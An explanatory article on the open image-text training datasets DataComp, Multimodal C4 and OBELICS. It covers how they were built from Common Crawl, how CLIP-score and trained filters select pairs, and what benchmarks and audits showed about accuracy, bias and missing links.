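# DataComp, Multimodal C4 and OBELICS: open image-text datasets built from Common Crawl

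## How does a web archive become training data for models that see and read?

DataComp, Multimodal C4 (MMC4) and OBELICS are open datasets for training AI models that handle images and text together. All three appeared in 2023 and draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and shares the results for free. Until then, most collections of this size belonged to companies. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *LAION-5B* that the public had no access to the 400 million captioned images OpenAI used to train its CLIP model, or to the 6.6 billion Google used to train BASIC. They built their own dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs for the German non-profit LAION and made it available to anyone.

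The 2023 datasets went beyond LAION's in different ways. Researchers from the University of Washington and a dozen other institutions built DataComp around CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and added a benchmark for comparing ways to filter it. MMC4 and OBELICS both keep the running text of web pages, with pictures placed among the sentences. MMC4 came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the Allen Institute for AI and others, and OBELICS came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data.

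### What the archive holds

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. The October 2026 snapshot covers 2.16 billion pages and takes up 371 tebibytes uncompressed. Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes three types of file. WARC files hold each web server's raw response, including the page's full HTML. WAT files hold metadata computed from those responses, including a list of the links on each page. WET files hold only plain text, so they can't be used to find images. An erratum to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) adds that until March 2025 the crawler cut off anything longer than one mebibyte, so the longest pages from the years these datasets draw on are incomplete.

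Common Crawl's archive lacks the images themselves. When a user asked about image files in the mailing-list thread *Get the links to all files of a certain type* (2023), Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl replied that the crawler "tries hard to avoid fetching any images". About 98% of the addresses it visits are HTML pages. The WARC and WAT files do contain links to images, so a dataset builder has to download the images from the websites that host them.

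The images are often downloaded years after the crawl. Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023) built MMC4, described in *Multimodal C4*, from pages crawled in April 2019 but fetched the images in the second half of 2022. In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) report finding 88 billion distinct pairs of image link and caption in the WAT files from 2014 to November 2022. Between December 2022 and March 2023 they tried about 40 billion of these and obtained 16.8 billion images, or 42%. Dead links and throttling by servers account for much of the shortfall. The Hugging Face team used 25 more recent snapshots and reports in *OBELICS* (2023) that 55% of 3.6 billion image links still worked.

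### One page, two kinds of data

HTML lets the writer of a page attach a short description to an image, called alt text. Browsers show it when the picture fails to load, screen readers speak it aloud for blind users, and search engines use it to index the page. For a dataset builder it is a free caption. Take an invented hiking blog with this code:

```
<p>The path to the lighthouse starts behind the harbour.</p>
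<img src="tower.jpg" alt="lighthouse walk cheap holidays">
<p>Take the left fork. The right one floods at high tide.</p>
<img src="fork.jpg" alt="">
<p>Seals rest below the tower until about noon.</p>
<img src="seals.jpg" alt="Two grey seals on a rock">
```

The same page yields very different training data depending on the format:

| Format | What remains of the page |
|---|---|
| Image-text pairs | tower.jpg with "lighthouse walk cheap holidays"; seals.jpg with "Two grey seals on a rock" |
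| Interleaved document | "The path to the lighthouse…", tower.jpg, "Take the left fork…", fork.jpg, "Seals rest…", seals.jpg |

To make image-text pairs, the builder needs only the link and the alt text, so the WAT file is enough. The photograph of the fork is left out because its alt text is empty, and so are all three paragraphs. The seals get a good caption, but the tower gets a string of words meant for a search engine. This is a common fault. Schuhmann and colleagues warn of spam and incoherent keyword lists, and *OBELICS* describes alt text as brief and often ungrammatical.

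An interleaved document is a sequence of text passages and images from one web page, which keeps each image near the text that explains it. OBELICS builds these documents from the HTML in the WARC files, which preserves the original order of text and images. MMC4 starts with existing cleaned text and uses software to match images to sentences.

### CLIP and the caption filter

Nobody can read billions of captions, so builders need an automatic test of whether a caption fits its picture. They usually use CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) of OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a short text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. It scales both vectors to length one, so their dot product equals the cosine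 of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Training works on batches of $N$ pairs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. Of the $N^2$ combinations in a batch only the $N$ with $i=j$ are real pairs, and training should raise their similarity and lower the rest. The loss for the images is

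$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. If that probability is 1, its negative logarithm is 0, and as the probability shrinks towards 0 the loss grows without limit. The loss for the texts has the same form with the roles swapped, so that each caption has to find its image:

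$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}, \qquad L = \frac{L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}}}{2}$$

OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs. A model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. It started at 0.07 and changed during training, but could not fall below 0.01. Suppose there are only two captions, the right one with a similarity of 0.30 and the wrong one with 0.20. At a temperature of 0.07 the right caption gets a probability of 81%, and at 0.01 it gets 99.995%. So CLIP can separate right from wrong captions almost perfectly while the similarity of a real pair stays far below 1, which is why the similarity thresholds in this field are stricter than they look.

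The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity between its image vector and its text vector. The score depends on which CLIP model computes it. OpenAI released several, including the small ViT-B/32, which divides an image into patches 32 pixels square, and the larger ViT-L/14. Gadre and colleagues found that the two models' scores are distributed differently over the same pairs, so a cut-off for one model does not carry over to the other.

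The same encoders can also classify pictures. Researchers write a sentence for each category in a test, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet", and assign each picture to the sentence whose encoding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The share of correct answers is called zero-shot accuracy because the model has had no training for that particular test. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2%, compared with 11.5% for an earlier method of this kind. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting the category name into "A photo of a…" and another 3.5 by combining 80 such templates, so two accuracies are comparable only if the templates match.

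LAION turned CLIP from a product of web data into a filter for it. The recipe behind LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, was the natural starting point for anyone building such a dataset in 2023:

1. Collect image links with alt text from Common Crawl's WAT files, and detect the language of the text.
2. Download the images, and discard pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.
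3. Compute the CLIP score with ViT-B/32, and remove every English pair below 0.28. For other languages the cut-off was 0.26, with a multilingual version of CLIP.

The score filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. LAION-2B is what was left in English, 2.32 billion pairs.

A ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B for 34 billion examples reached 75.4% on ImageNet, about level with OpenAI's original, but it took more computing. At OpenAI's own budget of 13 billion examples, Gadre and colleagues reported 73.1% for LAION-2B and 75.5% for OpenAI's private data. The filter might explain part of the gap. Schuhmann and colleagues had filtered with ViT-B/32 because the larger models were not yet out when they began, and they suspected that ViT-L/14 would give cleaner data. They also conceded that a dataset filtered with CLIP inherits CLIP's flaws and biases. Investigators later found child abuse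 images through LAION-5B's links, so the filter had not made the data safe either. Before DataComp tested the alternatives, there was little evidence on whether 0.28 was a good threshold, or whether a CLIP score was the right measure to filter by.

### Why anyone wanted whole pages

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, so they can write captions, whereas CLIP can only rank existing ones. DeepMind's Flamingo showed in 2022 that such a model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, given two photographs with captions and a third without, it writes a caption for the third. Zhu and colleagues mention that such a model can also be asked what two images in the prompt have in common.

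Web pages contain many sequences of that kind, which a collection of separate image-text pairs lacks. *Flamingo* (2022) states that the model's ability to learn from a few examples relies on interleaved training data. DeepMind collected that data from about 43 million web pages and called it MultiModal MassiveWeb (M3W). It took each image's position from the page's Document Object Model, the tree of elements that a browser builds from the page's code. DeepMind also trained Flamingo on image-text pairs, including 312 million it had gathered for their longer descriptions, and on 27 million short videos with captions.

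DeepMind did not release M3W, which held 185 million images, and Microsoft did not release the 71 million web pages used to train KOSMOS-1. Outsiders therefore could not train a comparable model or check how much interleaving images with text contributed. MMC4 and OBELICS were meant to make both possible.

### A dataset made of links

Each entry in the CommonPool download on Hugging Face consists of a link to an image, its alt text and metadata such as the image's original size, its CLIP vectors and scores, and the position of any faces. Gadre and colleagues cite safety and the collection's size as reasons for distributing links instead of images. MMC4 and OBELICS include the text of their documents but also provide the images as links. Users run a program that fetches the images from their original hosts. If a site has closed in the meantime, its images can no longer be fetched from there,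 though the accompanying text remains in the dataset.

Estimates of the loss depend on which links are counted. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead. For DataComp, 58% of download attempts failed, but its builders were working through raw links up to eight years old, while LAION had listed only images it had already downloaded. Links also continue to die over time. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. The dataset's builders archive their images for that reason, which they can do because the images are in the public domain.

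*Theia* (2026), which rebuilds part of another dataset released as links, attributes failed downloads to websites that block automated downloading as well as to deleted files. To collect exactly 100,000 intact images, its software replaced every failed link with a new one from the remaining 1.7 million, so anyone who repeats the process next year will get a different set of images.

The images that disappear also differ from those that remain. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of CommonPool, compared 1,000 images that no longer downloaded with 1,000 that did. On average, the lost images were larger and had more faces and higher CLIP scores. The differences are small, but the higher CLIP scores mean that the images a CLIP filter would keep are slightly more likely to disappear.

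The people who download the images also choose which ones to keep. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a new crawl of DataComp's links in which most losses after download came from the team's requirement that an image's shorter side be at least 256 pixels.

A link can also still work but lead to a different picture, because the owner replaced the file or someone took over the address to plant harmful training data. CommonPool's metadata includes a SHA-256 hash of each image, a fingerprint that stops matching if the file changes at all. This lets users reject a changed file, but not recover the original. Two teams that download CommonPool three years apart therefore train on different images, and a small difference in accuracy between their models may come from the different images rather than from the filter they meant to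 test.

The table describes the datasets at release. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model splits text into. The table's MMC4 counts come from Zhu and colleagues. *OBELICS* lists slightly higher ones, 103 million documents and 585 million images, probably from an earlier version. Both kinds of licence allow reuse with attribution. CommonPool's licence covers the index of links and captions but does not change who owns the pictures.

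| | CommonPool (DataComp) | MMC4 | OBELICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2023 | April 2023 | June 2023 |
| Crawl dates | 2014 to November 2022 | April 2019 | February 2020 to early 2023 |
| Format | image-text pairs | interleaved documents | interleaved documents |
| Images | 12.8 billion | 571 million | 353 million |
| Documents | none | 101.2 million | 141 million |
| Text tokens | captions only | 43 billion | 115 billion |
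| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | ODC-BY | CC-BY-4.0 |

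## What did DataComp show about filtering image-caption pairs?

DataComp's main result is that a CLIP model can learn more from nine passes over a ninth of a web collection than from one pass over the whole collection. Gadre and colleagues trained both models with the same code and amount of computing, so the difference came from the data. A CLIP model trained on their best selection, DataComp-1B, reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model of the same size. Later tests support the result for classifying pictures, but not for every use of the models.

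### Building CommonPool

The team cut its 88 billion link-caption pairs down in five steps:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Try to download a random part | about 40 billion |
| Keep the images that arrive | 16.8 billion |
| Remove unsafe text and images | 13.6 billion |
| Remove near-copies of test images | 13.1 billion |
| Draw a random sample | 12.8 billion |

Automatic classifiers flagged about 19% of the downloaded pairs as unsafe. The team then searched the pool for near-copies of the benchmark's test pictures, because a model that had already seen them would score too well. The team also blurred the faces that its software detected. None of these steps checks whether a caption fits its picture or selects pairs by language, so whoever filters CommonPool decides whether to do either.

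### A benchmark for datasets

DataComp fixes the model, the training code and the computing budget, and participants compete with datasets, whereas most machine learning benchmarks fix the data and compare models. In the filtering track, participants choose a subset of CommonPool. In a second track, they may use any data that doesn't overlap with the tests. A standard program then trains a CLIP model on the chosen data and tests it on 38 tasks without further training. Most are classification tasks, with subjects ranging from satellite photographs to tumour tissue. A few are retrieval tasks, in which the model finds the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The overall score is the average over all 38 tasks.

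To compare datasets of different sizes fairly, the benchmark fixes the number of training samples, counting repeats. With a budget of 12.8 billion samples, training passes over a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs twice and one of 3.2 billion four times.

DataComp has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. At each scale, the number of pairs processed in training equals the pool size. A run at the small scale took 4 hours on one A100 graphics processor, which a student can afford. A run at the largest scale took 81 hours on 512 of them, about 41,000 processor-hours, and trained a ViT-L/14 with the same amount of compute as OpenAI's original CLIP model.

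Filter rankings at small scales mostly predicted those at larger ones, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across scales. But the recipe that did best at the largest scale reached only 3.9% on ImageNet at the smallest, where a plain CLIP-score filter reached 5.1%, so a team that ran only small experiments would have rejected the recipe.

### The filters

Gadre and colleagues compared several simple filters. The counts here are for the 1.28-billion pool.

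- The basic rules keep a pair if the caption is in English and longer than two words and five characters, the image's shorter side exceeds 200 pixels, and its longer side is less than three times the shorter. They leave 298 million pairs.
- The text-based filter keeps English captions that contain the name of an ImageNet category, which leaves 317 million.
- The image-based filter first applies the rules on language and caption length. It then encodes every image with CLIP and sorts the vectors into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures. For each training photograph in ImageNet it finds the nearest cluster, and it keeps every pair in the clusters found this way, 293 million in all.
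- The CLIP-score filter ranks all pairs by their ViT-L/14 score and keeps the top 30%, or 384 million.

DataComp arrived at the 30% cut-off by trying many. A looser cut-off admits more bad captions, and a stricter one leaves so few pairs that training repeats each one too often. Shrinking the pool does not help by itself, since models trained on random subsets always did worse as the subsets got smaller.

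LAION's threshold of 0.28 was almost exactly the one DataComp's experiments support. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cut-off for CommonPool's top 30% is 0.281 with ViT-B/32, the model LAION used, and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. LAION's filter differed from DataComp's in using the weaker CLIP model and in dropping every caption that wasn't in English.

DataComp-1B consists of the pairs that pass both the image-based filter and the CLIP-score filter. It has 1.4 billion pairs, or 11% of the pool, so training on 12.8 billion samples uses each pair about nine times.

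### Results at the largest scale

| Filter | Pairs | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| LAION's | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| Both filters (DataComp-1B) | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.608 | 0.663 |

LAION's filter and DataComp-1B's keep nearly the same number of pairs, so the 3.7-point difference in ImageNet accuracy between models trained on the two resulting datasets comes from which pairs each filter keeps.

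DataComp tested whether CommonPool was better raw material than LAION's crawl and found the two about equally good. It applied LAION's filter to its own 1.28-billion-pair pool and compared the result with an equal number of pairs from LAION-2B. The model trained on CommonPool data reached 55.3% on ImageNet and an average score of 0.501, while the one trained on LAION-2B data reached 55.7% and 0.489.

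At the largest scale, a model trained on CommonPool data selected with LAION's filter scores 75.5%, while the published model trained on LAION-2B with the same number of samples scores 73.1%. The published model came from an earlier project, so its training settings may account for some of the gap. The often-quoted 6.1-point lead over LAION-2B therefore overstates the new filter's effect, and the 3.7-point lead over LAION's filter on CommonPool is a safer estimate.

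### A filter built around its own test

One of DataComp-1B's two filters selects images similar to those in ImageNet, which is also the main test. The test images were removed from the pool, so this isn't cheating, but it favors ImageNet in the results. Adding the image-based filter to the CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and the 38-task average by only 1.3. Across all the experiments, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the average, but its correlation with some individual tasks was negative.

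LAION's filter scored higher on retrieval, 0.620 to 0.608. Language may be part of the reason, because filtering by CLIP score alone keeps some captions in other languages. At the 1.28-billion scale, even the basic rules, which keep only English captions, beat the CLIP score on retrieval. But language can't be the only reason, because DataComp-1B is also English-only, and so is the text-based filter, which came last.

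*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) checked the ranking over a wide range of model sizes and amounts of computing. The team, which includes several of DataComp's authors, trained some models on 1.4 billion pairs from DataComp-1B and others on 1.4 billion from Re-LAION, the version of LAION's data reissued after a safety clean-up. The models trained on DataComp-1B were better at classification, and they kept that advantage as computing increased. On retrieval, the two datasets gave similar results, with Re-LAION slightly ahead.

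The same study roughly estimates how much repeating data lowers accuracy. Nezhurina and colleagues fitted a curve to training runs with little repetition and used it to predict the results of larger runs. For openMaMMUT, a model that learns to write captions as well as match them to images, the curve predicted 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet after 12.8 billion samples. The actual model, trained on each DataComp pair about nine times, reached 80.3%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to repetition. If they are right, a larger dataset of equal quality would be useful.

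### What a CLIP filter leaves out

The CLIP model that computes these scores was trained mostly on English captions. Hong and colleagues ran the top-30% filter on the small pool and counted who and what it kept.

Language had the largest effect on which pairs passed the filter. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed, compared with 30% of the pool as a whole. English therefore makes up about 57% of what the filter keeps. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates, while non-Western languages had lower ones. Websites under the country domains of non-Western states also passed less often. DataComp-1B excludes even more non-English text because its image-based filter requires English captions, which rules out nearly two thirds of the pool.

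The auditors used face-analysis software on about 11,000 images that showed a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. Hong and colleagues call the general pattern, in which groups that are rare in the pool become rarer still, "exclusion amplification". Their figures on race fit this pattern less well. Images that their method labelled white made up two thirds of the sample but passed less often than those labelled Black or Latino. Images labelled Asian passed least often.

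The labels are guesses by software, and the audit can't show that identity caused a pair to fail. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text. Stock-photo sites, which depend on accurate descriptions, had by far the highest pass rate of any category. The auditors also didn't train models to see whether the missing data made the models work less well for the people affected. Some evidence on that point comes from the original paper, in which Gadre and colleagues found demographic biases when their models classified faces. On geographically varied pictures, their models did better than models trained on ImageNet but worse than models fine-tuned on diverse, curated collections.

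Hong and colleagues advise against using OpenAI's CLIP to filter any future datasets. Researchers were already replacing it by then, but they did so to improve accuracy.

### Filters trained for the job

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) filtered DataComp's medium pool with many CLIP models and found no correlation between a filter's own ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy of models trained on the data it selected. Some filters worked as well as OpenAI's CLIP model despite scoring 30 points lower on ImageNet.

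Filters needed clean training data to work well. The team trained filters on 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a public dataset it considered high-quality, then replaced a growing share of these with raw web data. The filters' own accuracy declined gradually, but they became worse at filtering as soon as a little raw data was added. This is probably because a model trained on mismatched captions can no longer detect mismatches.

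For their best filter, Fang and colleagues trained a small ViT-B/32, starting from OpenAI's weights, on a private collection of 357 million pairs with human-verified captions. They then fine-tuned it on the training sets of ImageNet, MS COCO and Flickr30k, the last two of which are collections of captioned photographs. They kept the 15% of CommonPool that the filter scored highest, and called this dataset DFN-2B. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points higher than one trained on DataComp-1B, and averaged 0.669 against 0.663.

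DFN-2B is biased towards ImageNet more strongly than DataComp-1B is. With a mid-sized model, fine-tuning the filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2%, while the 38-task average slipped from 0.612 to 0.609. The gain carried over to drawings and unusual photographs of ImageNet's categories, whereas adding ImageNet's own pictures to the training data did not have this effect. So the filter finds useful data for those categories, but there is little benefit beyond them. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) describes the same bias in DFNDR-2B, a version of DFN-2B with extra synthetic captions, and attributes some weaker retrieval results to it.

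A good filter can be trained without a private collection of pairs. One trained on about 30 million public pairs filtered slightly better than OpenAI's CLIP at the medium and large scales.

Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, drop the idea of a fit between caption and picture and train a filter directly on usefulness:

1. A scoring model assigns a weight to each pair in a batch.
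2. A second CLIP model takes one training step on the weighted batch.
3. The second model is then marked on labelled examples from target tasks, such as ImageNet's training set.
4. The error signal travels back through the training step to the scoring model, which learns to give more weight to pairs that helped.

By itself, this reached only 31.6% on ImageNet at the medium scale, compared with 29.7% for DataComp-1B's recipe. The larger gains came from using the same procedure to combine twelve existing scores, which gave 35.9%, and from repeating the best pairs more often than others, up to 56 times, which gave 40.1%. That was 1.9 points above the best ImageNet result on DataComp's leaderboard in March 2025, but the average over all tasks was 37.5%, 1.3 points below the leaderboard's best.

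Missing images make filters harder to compare. Shechter and Carmon could download only 119 million of the medium pool's 128 million pairs, and they found that the missing pairs lowered the scores of rival filters by 0.1 to 1 point. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 22.3% of the same pool was missing in June 2024. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports recovering 11.49 million of the small pool's 12.8 million pairs.

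AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code the small pool and let it propose a filter, train, read the scores and try again. The agent clearly beat the top-30% CLIP-score filter, but that is a modest baseline, since Shechter and Carmon had already reported better results at the small scale. In the study's main experiment, on a different dataset, agents left to themselves mostly adjusted proportions and thresholds and rarely tried a new kind of method.

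The highest ImageNet accuracy at the medium scale is 40.1%. At the largest scale, DFN-2B's 81.4% was still the highest among the ViT-L/14 models that Nezhurina and colleagues compared in 2025. In their smaller-scale runs, DFN's data also outperformed DataComp-1B on both classification and retrieval.

### New captions for the same images

A filter can only discard a bad caption along with its image. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) kept the images and replaced the captions. They built a vision-language model on Meta's LLaMA-3 and used it to write new captions for about 1.3 billion images from DataComp-1B. The captions in the resulting dataset, Recap-DataComp-1B, are about five times as long as the originals. GPT-4V rated 10,000 captions from each set on a scale of 1 to 5, and the new ones averaged 4.14, compared with 3.71 for the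 originals.

Yet a CLIP model trained on the new captions alone reached only 36.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.7% for one trained on the originals. One of the paper's examples, a bird photograph originally captioned "Western Kingbird", suggests why. The new caption is a good description of a small gray and yellow bird with a black beak, but it omits the name, and ImageNet's labels are names. Web captions are often poorly written, but by people who knew what the picture showed and could name it.

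Mixing the two works better than using either alone. When the model saw the original caption 80% of the time, ImageNet accuracy barely changed, at 69.2%, but the share of MS COCO captions for which it ranked the right image first rose from 37.7% to 42.2%.

### Image encoders and the models that use them

CLIP's image encoder matters more in vision-language models, where it turns pictures into vectors for a language model, than for sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories, which few people use CLIP to do. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a prominent open vision-language model from Alibaba. Alibaba trained the model's image encoder from scratch on DataComp and in-house data, so outsiders can't tell how much DataComp contributed.

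Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenVision 2*, provide a cleaner comparison. They placed encoders of the same size into the same open vision-language model, Open-LLaVA-Next, and asked it about text in photographs (TextVQA), charts (ChartQA) and everyday scenes (GQA):

| Encoder's training data | TextVQA | ChartQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 62.8 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| LAION-2B | 59.4 | 50.8 | 62.7 |
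| DataComp-1B | 58.1 | 48.5 | 62.3 |
| DFN-2B | 57.0 | 42.7 | 61.7 |
| Recaptioned DataComp-1B (OpenVision 2) | 66.1 | 60.4 | 64.6 |

The order of the first four rows is nearly the reverse of their order on ImageNet. In the older LLaVA-1.5, DataComp-1B's encoder also trailed OpenAI's on TextVQA, 53.0 to 56.1. The differences are small for everyday scenes and large where the model has to read text. Selecting pictures that resemble ImageNet photographs probably removes many signs, documents and diagrams, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. However, in another vision-language model, BLIP-2, Fang and colleagues had found that DFN-2B's encoder was better than OpenAI's for answering questions about pictures, scoring 48.3% to 45.5% on one test.

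The last row of the table uses the same pool of images as the third, but with new captions and a different training task. *OpenVision* (2025) introduced a family of encoders trained on Recap-DataComp-1B. Its developers wrote that they built them because no fully open encoder consistently matched OpenAI's in this role. OpenVision 2 drops CLIP's matching task and instead trains its encoder to produce image features from which a small language model can generate the synthetic caption. For this version, the model that wrote the synthetic captions also received the original alt text, which can restore some of the lost names.

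*Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method again with GenLIP, a single network that takes in an image and predicts its caption word by word. GenLIP trained on Recap-DataComp-1B for eight passes, or 8 billion samples, and then briefly on 39 million images with long captions. It matched or beat strong competing models, including Google's SigLIP 2, which trained on 40 billion samples.

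## How do MMC4 and OBELICS combine images with running text, and did it improve models?

Training on the interleaved documents of MMC4 and OBELICS made models better at few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains a few worked examples. The benefit was clearest right after pre-training, the long first phase of training on web data. It mattered much less after fine-tuning, when developers train the model further on questions and answers.

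### MMC4: matching pictures to sentences

MMC4 starts from C4, a text dataset of 365 million web pages from the April 2019 crawl. C4 excludes repeated passages and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Zhu and colleagues chose it partly because other researchers had audited it.

C4 contains no images, so the team looked up each page in the original crawl and collected its links to JPEG and PNG files. It skipped links containing words such as "logo" or "button". Downloading the rest gave 1.37 billion images for 115 million documents. The team then removed repeated images, images less than 150 pixels wide or high (often navigation icons), and images with one side more than twice as long as the other (often banner ads).

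A page's HTML shows where each image appeared, but C4's cleaning had deleted some of the surrounding text. Multimodal C4 therefore ignored the original positions and used CLIP ViT-L/14 to score every image against every sentence on its page. It dropped images that scored below 0.15 with every sentence. This threshold is low compared with the 0.243 cut-off of DataComp's top-30% filter, which uses the same model.

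A method called linear assignment then places the remaining images. It allows each sentence at most one image and finds the arrangement with the highest total score. Suppose a page has two images and two sentences, with these CLIP scores:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Image B | 0.29 | 0.16 |

If each image is matched to its best sentence, both go with sentence 1. If each sentence must get one image, pairing A with sentence 1 and B with sentence 2 gives a total of 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. Pairing A with sentence 2 and B with sentence 1 gives 0.28 + 0.29 = 0.57, so linear assignment produces the second pairing. When a page has more images than sentences, each extra image goes with its best sentence.

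Linear assignment gave 34% of sentences an image, up from 22% when each image went to its best sentence, and lowered the average score only from 0.245 to 0.240. Zhu and colleagues checked 836 images from 200 documents by hand and judged 87.7% relevant to the document's topic and 80.4% a good match for their assigned sentence. They did not check how well the images' original positions matched, so these figures don't show whether CLIP's placements are better than the original ones.

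### OBELICS: keeping the page's own order

The OBELICS team started from the HTML of 25 crawls and discarded all but about one page in 300:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extract the main text | 41.2 billion |
| Keep English pages, remove near-duplicates and poor text | 1.1 billion |
| Download images, then filter images, paragraphs and whole pages | 365 million |
| Remove further duplicates, pornography and images whose owners opted out | 141 million |

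Language detection alone removed 63.6% of the documents. To judge quality, the team trained a classifier to distinguish sources such as Wikipedia from random web text. It also removed menus, headers and footers from the HTML, which made the files more than ten times smaller. This step also deleted tables and list items, so a recipe may lose its ingredients.

The program then reads the text and images in the order in which they appear in the code. *OBELICS* gives these main rules for what to keep:

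- **Images** must be JPG, PNG or WebP files with sides between 150 and 20,000 pixels, and the longer side can be at most twice the shorter. The rule against links containing words such as "logo" comes from MMC4.
- **Paragraphs** need at least four words, and at most 30% of their characters can be special characters. At least 30% of the words must be stop words such as "the" and "of", which keyword lists lack. At least 80% must appear in a list of words found more than once in 10 million web documents.
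- **Documents** must have 10 to 2,000 words and 1 to 30 images. The minimum shares rise to 35% for stop words and 90% for common words.

Paragraphs and documents also fail if their perplexity exceeds 1,500 under a language model trained on Wikipedia. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

The last step removes any image that appears more than ten times in the dataset, because most of these are ads or browser icons. If several pages have the same address or the same set of images, it keeps only the newest. It also removes paragraphs that occur at least three times on one website, such as "Share on Facebook", which cut the text by about 15%. The resulting dataset has 353 million images, of which 298 million are distinct.

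The team found that stricter cut-offs made the dataset smaller but no better, so it advises anyone who wants less data to take a random sample. In a manual check of 250 documents, 90% had images that were all clearly related to the text. About 7% contained spam, ads or other material that the filters missed.

### What each method gains and loses

*OBELICS* criticises MMC4 for repeating images. Only 60.6% of the images in MMC4's fewer-faces version are unique, compared with 84.3% in OBELICS. MMC4 also has no limit on images per document, so many of its images come from pages with dozens of pictures and little text, often spam or advertising.

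Unlike OBELICS, MMC4 includes a score for how well each image fits its sentence. The release has scores for every image-sentence pair on a page, so users can apply a stricter threshold or try another way of assigning images. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, raised the threshold to 0.24 to train an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo, which excluded 42.7% of MMC4's documents. They estimated that a threshold of 0.32 would exclude 88.7%, and that the share of remaining documents with only one image would rise from 38% to 58%. Stricter matching therefore removes many of the multi-image documents that make this kind of data useful.

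Which placement works better depends on the model. In *OmniCorpus*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same documents with the images either in their original positions or matched to the text by CLIP. Original positions worked better for models that read image vectors and words as one sequence. CLIP's placement worked better for models like Flamingo, which pass image information to the text through separate cross-attention layers. In OpenFlamingo, each word receives information only from the most recent image, which may be why a badly placed image does more harm in these models.

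### The first experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested MMC4 by training two 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenFlamingo, one on LAION-2B captions alone and the other on captions plus documents from a preliminary version of MMC4's "core" subset, which has stricter filters. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, a score that compares the words and phrases in a caption with those in human-written captions. With four or eight examples in the prompt, adding MMC4 raised the score by 20 to 30 points. The captions-only model scored lower with eight examples than with four, probably because it had not been trained on such long sequences.

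Gao and colleagues then trained five OpenFlamingo models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on LAION-2B and the full MMC4. The largest averaged 89% of the performance of DeepMind's model of the same size, but the gap widened as the prompt included more examples. Gao and colleagues suspect that MMC4's documents contain too few images, with a median of two after their filtering. They also noticed that the model's prediction error on MMC4 fell very slowly. They think this is because most of the words in a long paragraph can be predicted without the picture.

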